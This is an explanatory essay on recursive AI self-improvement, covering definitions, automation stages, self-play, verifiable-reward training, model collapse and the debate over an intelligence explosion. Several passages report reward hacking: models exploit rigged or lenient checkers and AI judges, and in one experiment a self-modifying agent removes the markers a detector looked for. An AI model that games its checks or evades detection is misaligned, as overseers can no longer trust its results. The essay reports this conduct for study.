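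Even Anthropic doesn't use the term entirely consistently. The report also refers to "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests there is a partial kind. Cunningham notes that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity grows faster and the gains compound.

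Other companies don't agree on a definition either. The Associated Press reported in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, September 2026) that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He added that experiments in which models train and improve new AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

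Thickstun is right if partial loops count. A coding assistant that helps its developers build a better one is in a loop, however weak. On this reading, recursive self-improvement already exists, and the harder question is how strong it is.

Yampolskiy's definition is stricter than Anthropic's in another way. He wrote that a true recursively self-improving system is supposed to escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This comes close to assuming what Good's argument is meant to prove. If a loop whose improvements shrink doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, it is no longer useful to ask whether recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion. Ord's definition has the advantage of leaving that question open, but it is so broad that saying a company has "recursive self-improvement" conveys very little.

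### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Several hundred people and thousands of copies of an existing model may build a new one on another company's chips, with older models grading some of the answers. Whether this is self-improvement depends on which of these count as part of the "self."

How much self-improvement is happening depends on what counts as the "self". If it is one trained model, there is very little, because the model helps to build its replacement while its own parameters usually stay the same. The whole laboratory, including its staff, has been improving itself for years, but so has any company that reinvests its profits in better equipment.

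With a still wider boundary, even Alder's chips might count. Suppose Alder paid for them by selling access to its earlier model. That model's earnings would then have contributed to its successor. In a 2026 paper in Cunningham's collection, the AI researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues call this kind of contribution an "economic feedback loop" and distinguish it from technological feedback, in which innovations speed up further innovation.

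*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* puts the boundary around the system that does AI R&D rather than around an individual AI agent. This seems the most useful choice because it covers research that people and machines do together, and the counterfactual test can then measure how much of the improvement comes from the AI.

Yampolskiy had a related worry about whether a system remains the same system as it rewrites itself. After a few rounds, most of the original code might be gone, so he suggested that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement". The system would then be creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. With trained models, there is no guarantee that the successor will have the same goals. The LessWrong post therefore describes misalignment, where an AI pursues goals other than the intended ones, as a danger in the easy version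 but not in the hard one.

Salvaggio also makes an argument about judgment, quoting *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". If people write the tests that decide which version is better, they are part of the self that improves. Salvaggio compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. The comparison is weaker where an outside check exists, such as measuring whether a program runs faster. It is more worrying for questions such as which research problem matters, where nobody has a reliable automatic check.

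### From assistance to a closed loop

The scale below combines Anthropic's stages with Chen and colleagues' distinction about who validates each improvement. Anthropic's stages run from people writing all the code to "closing the loop". In Chen and colleagues' terms, humans are "in the loop" when they review every change, and "on the loop" when automatic signals guide the work while humans audit the outcomes and control deployment.

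| Step | What changes | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | AI suggests code and ideas on request | Make every decision and put the pieces together |
| 2. Delegation | AI carries out whole tasks, including running and fixing its own code | Set each task and review each result |
| 3. Automatic checking | Tests or other models judge most results, so work continues without waiting for a person | Set goals, audit outcomes and decide what goes into the next model |
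| 4. Direction | AI chooses which experiments to run and when to abandon an approach | Set the overall aim and approve training and release |
| 5. Closed loop | AI designs, trains and validates its successor, which then does the same | Nothing that the loop needs, though they may watch it or stop it |

Anthropic says its work in mid-2026 was between steps 2 and 3. Agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents, and an automated reviewer read proposed changes, but human review had become a bottleneck. Claude still had large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose, which step 4 requires. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the 1,250 research papers they surveyed were at roughly step 3.

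Cotra defines her milestones by how removing people would affect progress, rather than by who does which task. At "adequacy", progress without humans is extremely slow but no longer zero. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", humans only hinder progress. In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because teams of agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it had. Her threshold for "full automation" of AI R&D is that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%.

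A higher step on the scale means more autonomy, but it doesn't guarantee faster improvement. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program is a closed loop within its tiny domain, yet it stalls at about 24%, while a laboratory at step 3 might be doubling its pace every year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also allows a loop to be highly closed with many people still in it, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

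Chen and colleagues make a further distinction, which can separate closed loops into two kinds. In "bounded self-refinement", the system improves against a fixed outside standard. In "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, it can also change the standard or the machinery of improvement. A system that rewrites code to pass a fixed speed test is bounded even if no human is involved. If it can also drop speed as a goal, it is open-ended, and people will find it much harder to tell whether a new version is better.

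### The same facts under different labels

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. A researcher named Yang, asked about such figures, told Der Spiegel (2026) that this isn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement. Humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check what it writes. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes partial automation, and he cites the Anthropic report as a minor example. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

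Yang and Ord could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening, because they differ only about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Suppose both believe that progress at Anthropic would be half as fast without AI, that the newest model helps more than the last one did, and that everything would stop if the staff left. Ord should then call this recursive self-improvement, and Yang should not.

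Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate and compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person could direct far more work. Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, responded to the excitement over the report by saying that data and computing power are bottlenecks. Evidence could settle this disagreement, since the two positions imply different rates of progress over the next few years.

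The choice of definition would matter most in a law. Ord suggests that the dangers might justify restrictions on recursive self-improvement, from careful monitoring to bans on certain approaches. A blanket ban using his definition would cover ordinary coding assistants at every AI company, while one using Anthropic's would not apply until an AI could already build its successor without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that anyone who describes a loop as autonomous should specify where and how much humans are involved. A law could also specify human involvement, for example by requiring a person to approve each new training run.

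## Can a machine teach itself?

A machine can teach itself as long as there is a way to check its results from outside. A chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself, with the rules of chess determining who won. A language model can get better at maths by training on its own answers, with an answer key or a computer program used to check them.

People use "self-teaching" for three different things. A model can learn from experience it produces, such as games or attempted solutions. A system can change its own code or parameters. A model can also write training data for a successor, which may outperform the original.

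### Self-play

The best-known case of a machine learning from experience it generates itself is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google's AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters, then plays against itself. Before every move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's first guess closer to the move the search chose, and its estimate of each position closer to the actual result. The next games start with a better network, which also improves the search.

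AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish, then one of the strongest, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It did not learn from human games, but people supplied the rules, the search method and the network design. The rules contributed most because they let the program play unlimited practice games and score each one correctly and automatically. Few activities outside games can be practised and scored this way.

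### One cycle with a verifiable reward

Language models learn from automatic checks of their answers instead. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), traces the name for this method, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", to a training recipe called Tülu 3. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025.

In one cycle, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen. A checker compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives it a score of 1 or 0. The training software then calculates

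advantage = (score − group average) / (spread of scores in the group)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A simpler variant trains the model to imitate the answers that pass. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and it writes eight answers to each of 1,000 problems. About 2,400 of the 8,000 answers will be right, and a perfect checker keeps exactly those. If all the problems are equally hard for the model, the share with at least one right answer is

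1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%.

A model that has a 30 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems can collect correct solutions to about 940 of them if it gets eight tries at each. Training on those solutions makes the model reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. But a 30 percent success rate could also mean that the model always solves 300 of the problems and never solves the other 700. Eight tries are then no better than one, and the model has nothing new to learn. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

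### What a faulty checker does

Now suppose the checker also passes 5% of wrong answers. Of the 5,600 wrong answers, 280 get through, so about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong (280 / 2,680). With the same checker on harder problems, where the model gets only 2% of its answers right, 71% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Even that is an improvement, because 29% of the accepted answers are now right, compared with 2% before. Later rounds depend on which wrong answers pass. If they pass at random, each round removes most of those that remain. But the 5% might all use one trick that works every time, such as printing the outputs the tests expect, and then the checker never removes them. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each case, assuming the model's new answers after each round have the same mix as the accepted ones.

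| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, random errors | 30 | 90 | 99.4 | over 99.9 |
| Easier problems, one reliable trick | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harder problems, random errors | 2 | 29 | 89 | 99.4 |
| Harder problems, one reliable trick | 2 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

In the last row, every answer passes the checker from the second round on, but 71% are wrong. Real training gives less clear-cut results because models don't copy the accepted answers exactly, and gains on practice problems only partly carry over to new ones.

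The theory gives a similar result for random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. The model learns if the difference is positive and gets worse if it is negative. In the example, the difference is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the faulty checker should slow learning only slightly.

Experiments mostly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and reversed all the verdicts for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training with correct verdicts, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. Replacing the tests with a small AI judge lowered the best score far more, from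 0.90 to 0.70, though this was a single run.

A model can ruin its own training by learning to exploit flaws in the checker that grades its answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers rigged a checker to pass any answer containing the keyword "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. With a different keyword, accuracy was 64.3%. A keyword that worked only half the time did no lasting harm, because the model didn't learn to use it. In another study, an AI judge that had not been rigged tended to approve answers with a reasoned-sounding opening, and the model learned to write only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

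Ordinary software tests seem to fall between these extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training with leaky tests led to about the same accuracy on separate problems as training with stricter tests. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs.

### Models that set their own problems

Training with verifiable rewards still needs problems, which people usually write. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. The model proposes a short program and an input. The system runs the program in Python to find the correct output, and discards the task if the program crashes or gives different outputs on two runs. The model then tries to solve the task, which may be to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It gets a reward for each correct solution.

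The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. The reward is one minus the model's success rate on the problem, or zero if its attempts always or never succeed. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875. In theory, this keeps the problems hard but solvable as the model improves.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across programming and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all of its practice problems were about code. Larger models gained more. A similar model scored only 1.4 points lower when it was not trained to set better problems.

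"Absolute zero" describes only the final stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people chose the kinds of task, the reward formula and the Python checker.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) removed the human text too. They started with two models whose parameters were random. One writes programs for a simple simulated computer that can in principle carry out any computation, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. Neither trains on natural data such as human text, yet the second model gets steadily better at predicting such data as the experiment uses more computing power. This is a proof of concept and does not yet rival ordinary training, but it suggests that some of what models learn from human data is general structure they could find elsewhere.

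Training on self-set problems can also make a model much worse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Absolute Zero's with and without the filter that rejects broken programs. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward design they tried. Some of these runs rewarded the model when its answers agreed with one another, and it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. This was easiest with ambiguous problems.

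Even a slightly loose filter caused trouble. When it let through 5% of the broken tasks, the model's agreement with itself on the training problems rose well above its accuracy on them, but its test score barely changed (67.4% to 66.8%). In a later run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced the same 5% leak. After 450 steps, accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% without the leak. The 5% error in the worked example affected wrong answers to sound problems, whereas this one lets through broken problems. A broken problem may do more damage because it goes back into the pool and influences the problems the model sets next.

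Even with the strict filter, the model eventually stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of its proposals were suitable new problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found another cause of such plateaus. Their problem-setting model learned to write long, contorted problems that were the right difficulty but taught the solver nothing useful. They added a third copy of the model, a "guide" that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a target problem the solver hasn't solved.

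Bailey and colleagues tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four tries each. This comparison favors the small model, because it had by then produced about 1,900 attempts and practice solutions per target and had trained on those same targets. In a fairer comparison, they estimated that their method would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. People had chosen the targets, and during a long trial run they had also read the generated problems and rewritten the guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of bad problem.

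### Does the training add abilities or only sharpen them?

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with verifiable rewards mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. They compared trained models with the "base" models they were built from, giving each up to 1,024 tries at a problem. The trained models won easily with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

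Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They concluded that training made the model use good lines of reasoning more often but lose some rarer ones.

If a self-improvement loop only sharpens a model's existing abilities, it has to stop once those abilities are reliable. Further progress then requires a better base model or knowledge from elsewhere.

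Later work disputes the conclusion more than the data. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. They attribute the loss to training too long on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, single-try accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

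Their own method concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved and avoids the decline. On three of four benchmarks, though, its score with 256 tries was almost the same as the base model's. The clear gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was three more problems solved in a 30-problem contest.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points for standard training. But a teacher had supplied worked solutions to about 20 hard problems in each of three rounds. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger teacher adds abilities, so this result doesn't refute them, but it does show that very little outside help can be enough.

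*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the best case that sharpening can produce new abilities. A long solution is correct only if every step is. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰). If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%). The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

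Whether an ability was "already there" also depends on how many tries the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain any solution. An untrained AlphaZero could likewise play a perfect game by luck, but that wouldn't mean it already knew chess. A thousand tries is a sensible limit, but a different limit would change what counts as learning a new ability rather than sharpening an existing one.

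The dispute was still open in late 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changed a model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training sharpens what the model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. This position fits the evidence best. But most of the experiments used fairly small open models, and the leading companies publish little about much longer training runs on much larger ones.

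### Systems that change themselves

In all these methods, a training program that people wrote changes the model's parameters. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more radical design, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its code, hardware, environment and goal. It then searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search. If it finds one, it makes the change.

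The main result is a theorem rather than a test score. The proof has to compare the rewrite with continuing the search, so the machine can't accept a small improvement when, under its assumptions, it would do better to wait. People supply those assumptions and the goal. But almost no useful change to a real program comes with such a proof. For example, nobody can prove that a new way of organising notes will help an agent fix software, although it is easy to test.

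The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes to its code instead of proving that they will help. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the code around it. In each cycle it picks an agent from the archive, shows it records of its own failures, and has it suggest and write one change to its code. The new version then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it still works. Less successful versions stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on one.

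After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20%. The improvements were better editing tools and ways of comparing several solutions. People supplied the benchmark and the language model, which did not change. In a side experiment about agents that pretend to have used a tool, one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector looked for. Requiring proof that each change was useful might have ruled that one out.

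Agents are not always good at writing their own improvements. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a test of "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

A model can also help to change its own parameters. In SEAL, a 2025 system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. A short training run on those notes updates the model's parameters, and it then answers questions without seeing the passage. Notes that lead to better answers are used to train the model to write better notes. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. People supplied the passages and questions, and the model tended to forget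 earlier passages as it learned new ones.

### Making training data for a successor

In the third kind of self-teaching, one model produces training data for the next. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained a model with reinforcement learning and had it write solutions to many problems. The company kept about 600,000 solutions that it judged correct, added about 200,000 other examples, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on all of them. That copy became R1 after more reinforcement learning. People still provided most of the problems, the standard for a good answer and the base model.

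DeepSeek also used these examples to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a maths contest, while the same base model scored only 47.0% after reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This shows how well a much stronger model can pass its ability to a smaller one. For a successor to surpass its teacher, the training data has to be better than the teacher's usual output, and here selecting the examples made it better.

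Without such selection, there is a risk of model collapse. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models degenerate when each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and the next model trains on a thousand texts from the current one. The chance that none of them mentions it is

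0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the next model never learns about the disease and can't pass on any information about it. The loss is permanent, and more losses follow with every generation.

The standard reply is that developers can keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of it in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding each generation's output to the real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, keeps the error in a simple mathematical model below a fixed limit however many generations follow. In the disease example, the next model could still learn from the original texts.

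The survey by Chen and colleagues similarly concludes that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system needs to be completely closed. Nobody knows how little outside information is enough. Keeping real data also only prevents decline and doesn't make a successor better than its teacher.

A correct checker does not guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of training on code in which the success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. The tests were sound, and the training process itself caused the collapse.

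### Where the corrections come from

All of these methods need a signal to stand in for human judgment about which version is better, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is true of improvement loops in general. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, because these accept no invalid proof. Running code comes next, since a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. AI judges are less reliable, and a model's own confidence is the least reliable.

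In the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, the strength of self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call it a pattern, not a measured law. This may be partly because researchers work where checking is easy. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), more than two thirds of surveyed self-improvement systems use a target that a machine can check. Across 22 fields, whether a field had an improvement loop depended on whether its results could be checked, not on how good models already were at it.

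Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found thousands of faults, including statements that are trivially true. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

At the bottom of the ranking, models do improve for a while. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. These rewards helped as long as the model tended to be confident when it was right, but every version eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. Some of Pu and colleagues' filtered runs used self-agreement and stayed stable, but they lasted at most 700 steps and had outside help, because Python checked that each problem had one definite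 answer.

A model's judgment of its own work can be useful because checking is sometimes easier than solving. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Chen and colleagues mention a system that got better at maths, science and coding using only unlabelled questions and the solutions that the model itself judged correct. Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their answers imperfectly. It is unclear how far a model can improve this way. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which models revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new content per revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. One outside check after the third revision was enough to get them adding new content again.

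For tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as essays or research proposals, much of the work in 2026 uses AI judges with written marking criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that systems in training learn to exploit these judges' weaknesses. Rewording the criteria over several rounds made no difference, and only a fixed rule about the order of the judge's output helped. The paper recommends basing the final decision on fixed, mechanical checks. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

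Salvaggio objects that models can get better at checkable tasks without getting better at everything else that self-improvement needs. The results from Absolute Zero are a partial answer, since practice on code greatly improved performance in maths. But maths is checkable too, and a model would most need good judgment about which problems to work on in order to direct its own development. Chen and colleagues split this judgment into two tasks. One is evaluating proposed research, and researchers can now test how well models do it. In a benchmark of 1,099 real proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether the research was sound.

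The other is choosing the questions and recognizing when one is no longer worth answering. A better checker doesn't help with this, because it only measures how well a system is doing on the question it already has. The closest example in the survey is a system that ran the final training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without people. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was rising while its results on an outside leaderboard that people had chosen were not, so it stopped relying on the internal score.

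## Does it follow that a machine able to design machines would set off an explosion?

It doesn't follow from what Good wrote, because he relied on at least four premises beyond the two he stated. One of these is that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design AI, and most of the philosophical debate is about whether that is true.

### Good's argument step by step

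Here is the reasoning written out, with the steps that Good left unstated marked as hidden:

1. People build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Designing AI, with all the experiments and hardware it takes, is one of them too. (hidden)
4. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better machine than itself.
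5. Each gain in intelligence yields a comparable gain in the ability to design AI. (hidden)
6. No limit to intelligence comes early. (hidden)
7. Each machine does build its successor, and quickly. (hidden)
8. Intelligence therefore explodes and leaves humans far behind.

If better machines are possible at all, it is sound to infer that the machine can improve on itself. People designed the first machine, so the best machine people can design is at least as good as that one. If the first machine can design something better than people's best, it can therefore design something better than itself. But the second machine can do the same only if it is a better designer than the first, and being more intelligent doesn't guarantee that.

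Even an endless series of better machines might not amount to much. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, and the gains then halve to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, yet

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so no machine ever gets more than about 21% beyond the first. If the gain stays at 10%, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent. Good's stated premises are compatible with both outcomes.

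A machine also has to recognise when it has made a better successor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the difficult case for broad self-improvement is when the evaluator must improve too, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who wins and don't need to improve.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that opponents could say exactly which part they reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This conclusion is much less dramatic than most singularity forecasts.

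Chalmers argued that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The step from there to smarter-than-human AI, or AI+, depends on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

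Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the best one to attack. When he replied to 26 commentaries in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it.

Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, which might be the 49 in the example above.

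All three of Chalmers's premises carry the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as a ban or an AI+ realising that it has nothing to gain from creating a successor. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

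Sufficiently steep diminishing returns would refute Chalmers, because they would mean that the ability was never there. They therefore don't count as a defeater, unlike a permanent ban on AI research, which would prevent a singularity without refuting him.

### Thorstad on the growth assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed attack on the proportionality thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies only that anyone has given good reasons to expect sustained, accelerating growth from there. In an earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published abstract he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

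Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one example, the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both replies are correct, and they leave Chalmers with little direct evidence.

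Nick Bostrom argues differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treats AI's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", his term for how hard it is to improve, and expects an explosion if effort is high while recalcitrance stays low. Part of his case is that computers had kept doubling in power under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law had risen eighteenfold since 1971. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough to turn existing software into a superintelligence. That is possible, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

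Thorstad's own reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, physical resources run short, and one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instant and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. But he goes too far when he says a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. In his example, the bottleneck only limits the speed-up, and research at ten times the normal pace would still be extraordinary.

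He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure.

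Part of the disagreement is about how fast an explosion has to be. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, and he thinks exponential growth like this is often too slow to count as an explosion. It would be fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed an explosion to take decades.

### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement as credible.

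Another reply is that progress could speed up even if machines never become better designers than people. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once AI's cognitive labour is about as large as that of humans, total research effort would surge. On this account, research could accelerate greatly even if the proportionality thesis is false, because the acceleration depends on the number and speed of AI researchers.

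That reply assumes that copies of an AI researcher add up the way human colleagues do. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected that five copies of ChatGPT don't give you ideas five times as good, and that a company staffed by clones would share every blind spot. The paper's side replied with the example of duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop different ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less talented people. Both effects are probably real, so the question is how many copies it takes before the shared blind spots outweigh the talent.

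Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't establish the growth premise, but the premise may still be true. Some researchers who take self-improvement seriously now share part of his caution. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained growth towards infinity is a strong assumption, and Toby Ord finds it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Researchers have also begun to use data to estimate how likely the premise is to hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fitted a model to recent AI progress and found that software alone produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations.

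### Chollet on situation and civilisation

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argues mainly that intelligence depends on its situation: "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." Most of what people can do comes from books, tools and other people. No one could build an AI alone, so Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI. He concludes that such an AI will be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

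Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would wrongly imply that humans couldn't have become far more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their environment. He also argues that one mind can sometimes outdo a civilisation's accumulated effort. People had developed the game of Go over a very long time, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

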